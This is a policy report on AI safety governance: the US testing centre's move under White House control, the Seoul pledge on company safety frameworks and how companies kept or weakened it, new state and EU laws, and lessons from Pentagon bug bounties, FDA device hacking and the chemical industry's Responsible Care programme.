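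In late September the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A more important change had begun about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information. It also reports that the administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

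The Associated Press gave a similar account on 8 November, based on two anonymous former officials. They said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

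Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because the Fable decision showed that the president's circle could leave testers out, and an official based in the White House is more likely to be included next time.

Critics fear that politics will shape decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre may soften or bury findings to please the industry. There is no evidence that anybody has altered a result. But while the centre published its reports, outsiders had some chance of noticing one that looked wrong. The White House removed this check in the same year that it took closer control of the testers, and each change makes the other harder to accept.

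Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, one of the critics whom the Associated Press quoted, has also proposed a way round the problem. In the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), she and Nicholas Garcia argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence of federal agencies. They want a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers could no longer pick friendly ones. But the plan would still need government oversight, which would require some of the independence that they expect agencies to lose. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is more pessimistic about the administration, citing its gutting of agencies and openness to outside interests.

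### The bill to put the centre into law

The centre exists through decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries, so Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its tasks with a press release. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the news that the reports had stopped.

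The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 appropriation but only about a quarter of what the UK institute gets. Obernolte himself called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million and the removal of a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Transformer reports that a procedural rule also stopped the committee from going above $20 million. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to settle it later. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

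A law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre, and the prospect of steady work might help the centre recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. For now, though, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that, with the extra money, the centre could do that work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

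A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included the $100 million and would have required frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. But it would also have overridden many state AI laws, and too few Democrats would accept that. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for the centre to have more money and support. That may reflect a sincere interest in good testing, but OpenAI also risks little by supporting a centre that cannot block its releases.

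### Testing that only officials can see

The centre did well by several of the standards used to judge a contest. It got early access to models, sometimes without their safeguards, and it returned to the same companies repeatedly. But the DEF CON organisers published the participants' conversations, and by late 2026 an outsider could learn more about that one weekend in Las Vegas than about the centre's previous six months.

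Whether this counts as sustained testing depends partly on who the testing is for. Secret results can serve to warn the government if someone with authority reads them, and the centre has some material it could never publish in full, such as the attacks from the Gray Swan contest. But if the purpose is to let buyers, other researchers and voters judge the models, the series stopped in June 2026, even if the centre has run more tests since. Drivers would likewise get little from car crash tests if the results were kept secret, and the Associated Press points out that the federal agency that runs those tests publishes its data and sets safety standards.

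Secrecy can also harm the testing. An official who sees only a one-page summary could easily mistake a jump like the one in Claude's hacking score for a new danger, or overlook a real danger. Outside researchers who have the full report can catch such mistakes, as well as more obvious errors like the two different figures for o1. Since June 2026, only the government and the companies have been able to check the centre's reviews in this way.

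## The Seoul commitments on company safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, so anyone could check whether a company had met it. By December 2025 there were 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a framework. Reviewers found most of the documents vague, and by mid-2026 four leading companies had weakened their promises to stop work on models they could not make safe. Meanwhile, the EU and several American states were making frameworks a legal requirement.

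### A promise with a deadline

A safety framework sets danger levels, called thresholds, and the company tests new models against them. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's framework rules out releasing such a model until strong safeguards are in place. Deciding this early matters because a company will find it harder to be strict once it has a finished product and a launch date.

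AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text of the pledge. The companies promised to assess each model's risks before deploying it and to define thresholds for intolerable risk clearly enough to tell when a model had crossed one. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company could therefore keep this promise by stating that no outsider took part.

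The companies also reaffirmed the White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item, still without dates or measures. The framework was new, and anyone could check whether a company had posted one on its website. After Bletchley, by contrast, officials had argued for months about whether a company had "worked together" with a government on testing.

Each company largely decided what its safety framework contained, setting its own thresholds and judging its own test results. Governments would contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies could also change their approach later if they published their reasons.

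All seven original White House signatories signed the pledge, as did Cohere and IBM. The other seven initial signatories were xAI and companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the pledge drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

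### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories just after the 10 February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

xAI was the clearest case of lateness. It published a draft in February that Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as largely placeholders, and set itself a new deadline of 10 May. It missed that one too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. A fuller version appeared in August, six months after the Paris summit. In the meantime xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at Seoul to disclose what its models could do.

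By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 companies had published frameworks and six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026.

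Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, a mediocre record for a promise that a company could keep by posting a document. Still, the pledge probably caused some companies to write one. Every framework METR found came from a signatory, and nine of the 12 companies adopted theirs after the pledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading developers that did not sign, have not published one. The companies that signed may have been the ones willing to write a framework anyway. But the deadline makes an effect easier to see here than with the White House commitments, where nobody knows when most of the companies' efforts began.

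### What the frameworks contain

METR checked which elements the 12 documents had in common. Nine had thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The pledge called for thresholds and for a commitment not to develop or deploy a model that was too risky, so a document needed all three elements to fulfil it. Only six of the 20 signatories had written one that did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the Emirates. This is a fairly generous test, since it covers only whether each element is present.

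In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. The median company got 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

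The benchmark is demanding because nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. But most of the companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices their competitors already used. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The order of the top companies is less informative than the gap in scores. The score has four equally weighted parts, and Anthropic leads because of its governance score, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. OpenAI averages about 33% on the other three parts and Anthropic about 29%. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

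The Seoul text called for thresholds that could be checked, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for thresholds with numbers in them. Many relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. That threshold cannot be checked. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 15% complete it with one. One company could call the difference meaningful and another could call it noise, without either breaking its framework.

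The companies promised little about outside testing. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders review how it tests its models, and all 12 scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. G42 promised annual external audits. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures.

Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written frameworks, so a careless company with a well-written framework would score higher than a careful company with a thin one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly fills this gap by covering companies' practices as well as their policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI,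 and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the overall grades reflect its point of view. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant here.

| Company | Conditions for halting, December 2025 (METR) | Framework score, December 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Development and release | 34% | B- |
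| OpenAI | Development and release | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Development and release | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Development and release | 20% | C |
| xAI | Release only | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | Not scored | F |

The two sets of marks put these companies in nearly the same order, although the reviewers used different methods. Z.ai's D- is generous for a company without a framework, and the experts gave it some credit for its dedicated safety team.

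The institute's reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI did best on outside testing, but it acknowledged that the outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### The promise to stop

The commitment not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model was the strongest in the Seoul text, and companies have since retreated from it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. In the February 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

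The argument for such a condition is serious. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses alone loses customers and makes the public little safer. Anthropic had already reserved the right in its 2025 framework to lower its safeguards in that situation, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If every company adopts the condition, however, each may continue because the others are continuing, and the first to lower its standards allows the rest to do the same.

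The Seoul pledge made no exception for competition. It let companies revise their approach if they explained why, so rewriting a framework is not in itself a breach. However, Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge. A company would break the pledge outright if it released a model it had itself judged too risky, but vague thresholds make it easy to avoid making that judgement.

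### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) write that a spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published one. It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government testers had seen the model.

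The first safety report came almost a month after the release, according to the campaign group PauseAI, and did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google did not name the testers, or state whether they included a government, in any of the technical reports it published by June.

On 29 August, an open letter organised by PauseAI and signed by 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on it that day. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later listed 63 signatories, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

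A Google spokesperson now gave TIME a fuller answer, saying the company had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. But Google had given the institute access only after the release.

Google had made several promises that might apply, and the case looks different under each.

- *The White House commitments of 2023.* Google promised to publish reports on its safety tests for major new models. It eventually did so. The text set no deadline, so a report that arrived weeks late satisfied the wording while missing the purpose, since people were already using the model.

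- *The G7 code of conduct of October 2023.* Google agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations. The passage that Nolan and Kahn quote has no deadline for a report either.

- *The Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment.* Google stated that it had tested the model internally before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The companies also agreed to consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate". Google's home government is the American one, so late access for the British testers did not break this promise as written. PauseAI claims only that Google violated its spirit.

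- *The Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part.* PauseAI accuses Google of an outright violation here, and this is its best-supported charge. For five months Google did not tell the public whether any government had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Google could reply that it had promised to describe its general process, not to list the testers of each model. That would be a fair reading of the text, but it does not explain why the company would not answer such a simple question.

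- *The Bletchley pledge.* The written statement never required Google to give the UK institute early access.

The British testers' late access to the model was the most damaging fact, but it broke no specific written promise. The pledge did not entitle a British institute to access an American company's model, and companies had set a date for publishing frameworks but not for the reports on individual models. The most likely breach was a failure to answer a question.

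Other companies fell short too. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 lacked detail. The pressure may still have had some effect on Google, which let the UK institute test Gemini 3 before its release. Google later updated its Deep Think model and told Model Republic that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied and that it had done some additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggested that Deep Think users had been using a new, unannounced model for that week.

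### The later summits and the network of institutes

By the time the frameworks were due, governments had begun to talk about subjects other than safety. The first meeting, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, and the one in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued there for "pro-growth AI policies". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but China, which had not signed the Seoul Declaration, did. The next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

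The change of emphasis mattered because publicity was the only means of enforcing the pledge. If ministers had met in Paris to discuss safety, they would have had an obvious opportunity to ask Mistral, a French company, where its framework was. Instead, small nonprofits did much of the checking, and no company had to answer them.

According to the UK government, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders compare companies and notice when one set its limits too high, but in the frameworks that reviewers examined in late 2025, each company still used its own thresholds.

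The network of government testing institutes lasted better. Ten countries and the EU backed scientific cooperation in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Members later ran the joint tests that Singapore led, and published results as late as 2026. This sustained work did not depend on each summit's theme. But the tests measured how models behaved, not whether companies had respected their own thresholds, so the network did not supply the outside check that the frameworks lacked.

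### Four laws

Lawmakers did more to fill that gap. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. METR quotes a clause that requires the framework's risk levels to be measurable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

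California's SB 53 applies to large frontier developers whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. A company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's outside testers had not yet finished their work at that stage. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

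New York's RAISE Act will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rule | Main duty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
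| Seoul pledge | Publish a framework with thresholds | Deadline of February 2025; no penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Give the AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Duties since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
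| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The duty to report incidents, now law in California, is a real addition. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its policy on notifying governments of serious incidents, the company said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

The laws are stricter than the pledge in some respects, but the pledge goes further than the EU code on publication. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, whereas under the code a company gives its framework to an office in Brussels. Mistral, which signed both, could thus satisfy the code with a document the public has never seen.

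### A draft for the law, or a delay?

The company frameworks appear to have served as a draft for the EU code and SB 53. METR prints extracts from the frameworks beside the matching clauses of both, and they share the same structure of thresholds and tests. A legislator who wanted to require such a document could point to a dozen companies that had already written one, which weakens the objection that it can't be done. xAI's framework shows how a voluntary document can become a legal one. After missing two deadlines for the voluntary framework, xAI (2025) updated it on 30 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and declared near the top that it complied with the Californian act.

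The Seoul pledge deserves only part of the credit, because lawmakers could have copied the three frameworks that already existed. It helped to spread the practice from three companies to 12. It cannot have inspired the AI Act itself, because EU governments gave final approval to the Act on the same day that the companies made the pledge. The code of practice came later and could draw on the published frameworks.

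The laws also share some weaknesses with the Seoul commitments. California requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses, but lets the company choose them. A company that has removed a promise to pause from its framework is not bound by it. Fines may also push companies towards vaguer wording, since specific commitments are easier to violate, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. The European requirement for measurable risk levels addresses this problem better than a fine alone.

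The other reading is that the pledge gave governments an excuse to delay legislation. The best evidence for this comes from Britain, which co-hosted the summit. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) quotes a reply that began, "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves." The department thus offered the pledge in answer to a question about legislation, though it did not argue that the pledge made a law unnecessary. More than two years later, Britain still had no law making such commitments mandatory, although its ministers had promised one.

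The argument that the pledge delayed legislation is weaker elsewhere. California legislated within about 16 months of the Seoul summit, and companies' failures to keep their commitments gave supporters of regulation an argument they would not have had without the pledge. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn during the Gemini dispute that if companies kept failing to meet their own commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

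The stronger complaint is that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement, as Axios observes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause in February 2026, while the first compulsory independent audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028.

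## Earlier evidence from outside AI: bug hunts and industry pledges

The AI contests and pledges are too recent to know their long-term effects, but some in other fields are old enough to study. In 2016 the Pentagon ran a public bug hunt for just over three weeks, then opened a permanent channel for reporting flaws that still operates. Medical device makers let hackers attack their products at DEF CON with their regulator present, and Congress later gave that regulator explicit powers over cybersecurity. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies promised to run their plants more responsibly, but researchers found that they cut pollution no faster than companies that had made no such promise.

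### Hack the Pentagon

From 18 April to 12 May 2016, the US Department of Defense paid hackers to find flaws in five of its public websites. Technology companies had used such bug bounties for years, but this was the federal government's first. The department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants, recruited with help from HackerOne, the company that ran the hunt. They sent in 1,189 reports, the first after 13 minutes. The department accepted 138 of these, or about 12%, as valid and unique. Reading and rejecting the other 1,051 was a large part of what HackerOne was paid for.

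Most participants found nothing to report. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, about 250 people submitted at least one flaw. The department's earlier security tests had missed all 138 accepted flaws. The organisers could therefore show that the crowd had added to expert testing, which the organisers of the 2023 AI contest could not. The department fixed all 138 flaws because it had a team ready to make repairs while the hunt was still running.

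The hunt cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. That is less than $1,100 per flaw, and the department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. The saving is probably real but smaller than it looks, since the $150,000 covered only the contract, not the wages of the repair team or of the lawyers who worked out whether the department could pay bounties. The targets were also fairly easy. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, later described them as static websites that weren't operationally significant.

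### How the event became a routine

In the Department of Defense's *Building on the Lessons Learned from Hacking the Pentagon*, dated 21 November 2016, Carter announced a policy that told anyone who found a flaw in a Pentagon website how to report it legally. He also opened registration for a second bounty, Hack the Army. He said he took both steps because the first hunt had succeeded. Carter had an interest in calling the hunt a success because he had backed it, but his statement is still better evidence that the hunt led to these steps than the order of the dates.

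The legal protection came first. During the hunt, participants had permission to use specified techniques on five websites for a few weeks. The November policy gave everyone similar permission on all the department's public websites, with no closing date. The department could do this easily because it owned the websites.

The programme also needed an organisation to run it. The Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists whom Carter had recruited from industry, had organised the hunt, but the permanent channel went to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, an established body within the Air Force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020), a standing instruction, made the centre the single point of contact for people reporting flaws. It also required the part of the department responsible for a faulty system to remove the flaw or reduce the harm it could do.

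Melissa Vice, the programme's director, explained the procedure in AFCEA's *Combating Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Her staff check each report and pass it to the military's network command, which finds the system's owner. No part of the department can opt out, and owners have seven days to deal with a critical flaw, 21 for a medium one and 60 for a low one. Vice's staff then test the repair and send it back if it has not worked.

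| | Bug hunt, 2016 | Permanent channel, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 days | Almost nine and a half years |
| Targets | Five websites | At first public websites, later all publicly accessible systems |
| People who reported flaws | About 250 | 5,749 |
| Reports | 1,189 | 59,698 |
| Reports accepted | 138 | 33,086 |

The figures for the permanent channel, from the DoD Cyber Crime Center's monthly bulletin *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), average about 530 reports a month. That is fewer than half as many as the hunt drew in under a month, even though the channel covers far more targets. An event with prizes and a deadline is evidently better at attracting many reports quickly, but the channel has now produced about 240 times as many usable reports because it never closed. The comparison is rough, since the centre counts "actionable" reports and the hunt counted valid and unique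 flaws. The totals also don't show that the Pentagon's systems are safer, because people who search more systems will find more flaws.

Funding has been the weakest part of the arrangement. By 2017 the department had contracts with two security firms that any of its branches could use to run a bounty, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that almost all the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned in spring 2025 under pressure from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. The reporting channel continued because a different organization ran it, but the bounties needed a new owner. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the centre took them over after the service dissolved, and that it had requested money for them in the 2028 budget cycle.

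A permanent channel can also work badly. Federal agencies outside the Pentagon must have a similar policy, including the Department of Commerce, the parent department of NIST and the US centre. The Commerce inspector general's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (November 2025) found that the policy left out some systems that anyone could reach over the internet and restricted the tools outsiders could use. The department had not always fixed flaws completely or on time. The programme had an owner, deadlines and a legal route for reporters, but nothing reliably made the department's bureaus meet the deadlines. The auditors recommended an automated system to prompt action on late repairs.

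### Websites and models

The Pentagon owned the websites, gave permission to attack them, paid the hackers and made the repairs. With a frontier model, only the developer can do most of this. A government can offer prizes for attacks on a model, but it can't order the developer to fix the model unless a law gives it that power, whereas the Pentagon could order its own branches to make repairs.

The Pentagon's programme for its contractors is a closer parallel, because those companies own their systems and choose whether to join. A one-year pilot produced useful findings, but only about 40 of an estimated 300,000 companies took part. The DoD Cyber Crime Center counted 1,019 reports, of which just over 400 described real flaws, and estimated that the pilot had saved $61 million. Vice based this on a figure of $4.3 million for each breach avoided, so the estimate holds only if the 400 or so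 flaws would otherwise have led to about 14 breaches, which nobody can check. The department opened a full programme in June 2024 and hoped to enrol about 1,500 companies within one to three years.

Repairs are also harder to verify in AI. If a website reveals its password file when someone types a certain address, a tester can check the repair by typing the address again. But a model may give a harmful answer only some of the time. Suppose an attack worked in 20% of attempts before a repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the attack would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and 30 times in a row about 0.1% of the time. A tester who saw 30 straight failures could therefore establish that the repair had an effect, but only on that attack. Someone may still get the same harmful answer by rewording the request.

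The Pentagon's deadlines would also need to change. A developer can often add a filter within seven days, but retraining a model may take much longer. And because developers keep replacing their models, an AI version of the rule would have to require testers to repeat old attacks on each new model before anyone could close a report.

### The medical device lab and its regulator

The organisers of the 2023 AI contest modelled it on a lab run by the Biohacking Village at DEF CON. According to AI Village, the lab's founder had worked out how to persuade a reluctant industry to come to the conference and see that the hackers meant well. Participants looked for any flaws they could find in real devices, and the manufacturer heard about each flaw first so that it could start on a repair. Once the company had dealt with the flaw, the finder could publish it and take the credit. The AI contest instead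 had set topics, points and a six-month wait before disclosure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the manufacturers, was closely involved. A company needs the FDA's clearance or approval to sell most of the relevant devices, such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. In 2016, the agency also issued guidance on gathering and sharing information about flaws in devices already in use, as FDLI's *Medical Device Cyber Security* (2019) describes. Such guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that will soon need approval for its next product has good reason to take it seriously.

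The FDA also acted as a referee in 2018, after researchers demonstrated flaws in Medtronic's devices at another security conference. The agency investigated the findings itself, and one of the researchers said it had not relied on the company's account, according to a column reposted by the Jewish World Review. He hoped manufacturers would learn not to play down such reports. Hackers at an AI contest have had no equivalent body to turn to if a developer dismisses their findings.

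For the 2019 conference, the FDA led a campaign called We Heart Hackers, which asked manufacturers to bring their products. Suzanne Schwartz, the FDA official in charge, told KPBS (2019) that manufacturers had volunteered more than 40 devices and that the agency's presence had created a "safe space" for companies that might otherwise have stayed away. Philips (2019) publicised its participation and emphasised the FDA's backing. *Hackers are going after medical devices*, a newspaper column from that summer, reports that Medtronic brought a newer version of its insulin pump and that Abbott paid for a mock hospital in which participants defended the devices against an attack. The Biohacking Village's *Call for Devices* explains that volunteers from the FDA, the Department of Homeland Security and other bodies were available to help with disclosures.

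But the FDA wanted more than goodwill. A year earlier, Schwartz (2018) had told a security conference that the agency might ask for powers to require manufacturers to build devices that they could update, supply a list of the software inside each one, and have a procedure for handling reports of flaws. Congress passed a law covering all three in December 2022. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a new internet-capable device has had to show the FDA how it will find and repair flaws after the sale, and give the agency the software list.

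The lab did not delay this law, contrary to what the substitute view might suggest, since the regulator was courting hackers and seeking powers at the same time. It is harder to say whether the lab helped bring the law about. Schwartz's slides cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two cyberattacks that spread around the world in 2017, and those attacks probably did more to persuade legislators than the lab did. The lab could give companies practice. By the time the law required them to have a procedure for handling reports of flaws, some had been taking reports from hackers in person for years.

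The AI organisers could copy the lab's methods, but they had no equivalent of its regulator, the FDA. The White House had influence over the companies it asked to join the 2023 contest, but none of them needed its approval to launch a model. A device maker that refused to cooperate with the FDA would still have to submit its next application to the agency.

Testers also have less access to most AI models than to medical devices. A researcher can buy a second-hand insulin pump and test it without asking anyone, which gives its maker a reason to cooperate. Outsiders can test an AI model this freely only if anyone can download it. Downloadable models also share the worst problem of old medical devices, which is that their developers cannot repair every copy. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can update it for every user at once. This makes repairs easier than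 in medicine, but outsiders may be testing a different version from one week to the next.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The Canadian industry responded with a pledge programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Every member had to sign up and follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years members largely assessed themselves, and the programme had no explicit penalties for companies that fell short.

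King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using about a decade of data, starting in the late 1980s, from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. Because the law required these reports, the data covered chemical companies outside the programme as well as members. King and Lenox adjusted for each plant's size and type of chemicals business, since a large plant usually releases more than a small one, however well it is run.

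Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. The comparison matters because pollution was falling across the industry. Suppose members cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 60 while non-members cut theirs from 50 to 28. The association could truthfully announce a 40% reduction, even though companies that had made no pledge achieved a 44% reduction.

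King and Lenox attributed the result to the lack of sanctions. Every member benefited from the programme's reputation, so a company could join and leave the spending on cleaner plants to others. They also found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. These companies had more to gain from a respectable label, but they may also have had more cheap improvements available, which makes their failure to improve faster than other companies more striking.

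Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, had mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members, which supports King and Lenox. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Both studies used statistical methods to account for companies having chosen to join.

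The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's plant and may kill its workers, so the company has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. A pledge may therefore work best where it helps companies do something already in their interest. AI companies likewise have stronger commercial reasons to stop customers' data from leaking than to spend months looking for dangers that would mainly harm outsiders.

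In the mid-2000s the American association required members to obtain outside certification instead of relying on self-assessment. An auditor now had to confirm that a company had a working system for managing safety and environmental risks. This closed one of the gaps King and Lenox had identified, but the 2013 studies did not measure its effect because their data end in 2001. The auditors also did not certify how much a company polluted. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar limit, since its auditors are to check companies' controls but need not test the models themselves.

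Nobody could yet repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies. It needed the same measurements from many plants over many years, including plants whose owners had signed no pledge. Wang and colleagues had no such comparison for the White House commitments, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The frequency of serious incidents might one day serve as a common measure, now that California requires large developers to report them whether or not they have signed a pledge. But a company that looks harder for incidents will also have more to report, whereas the chemical plants reported known substances by weight.
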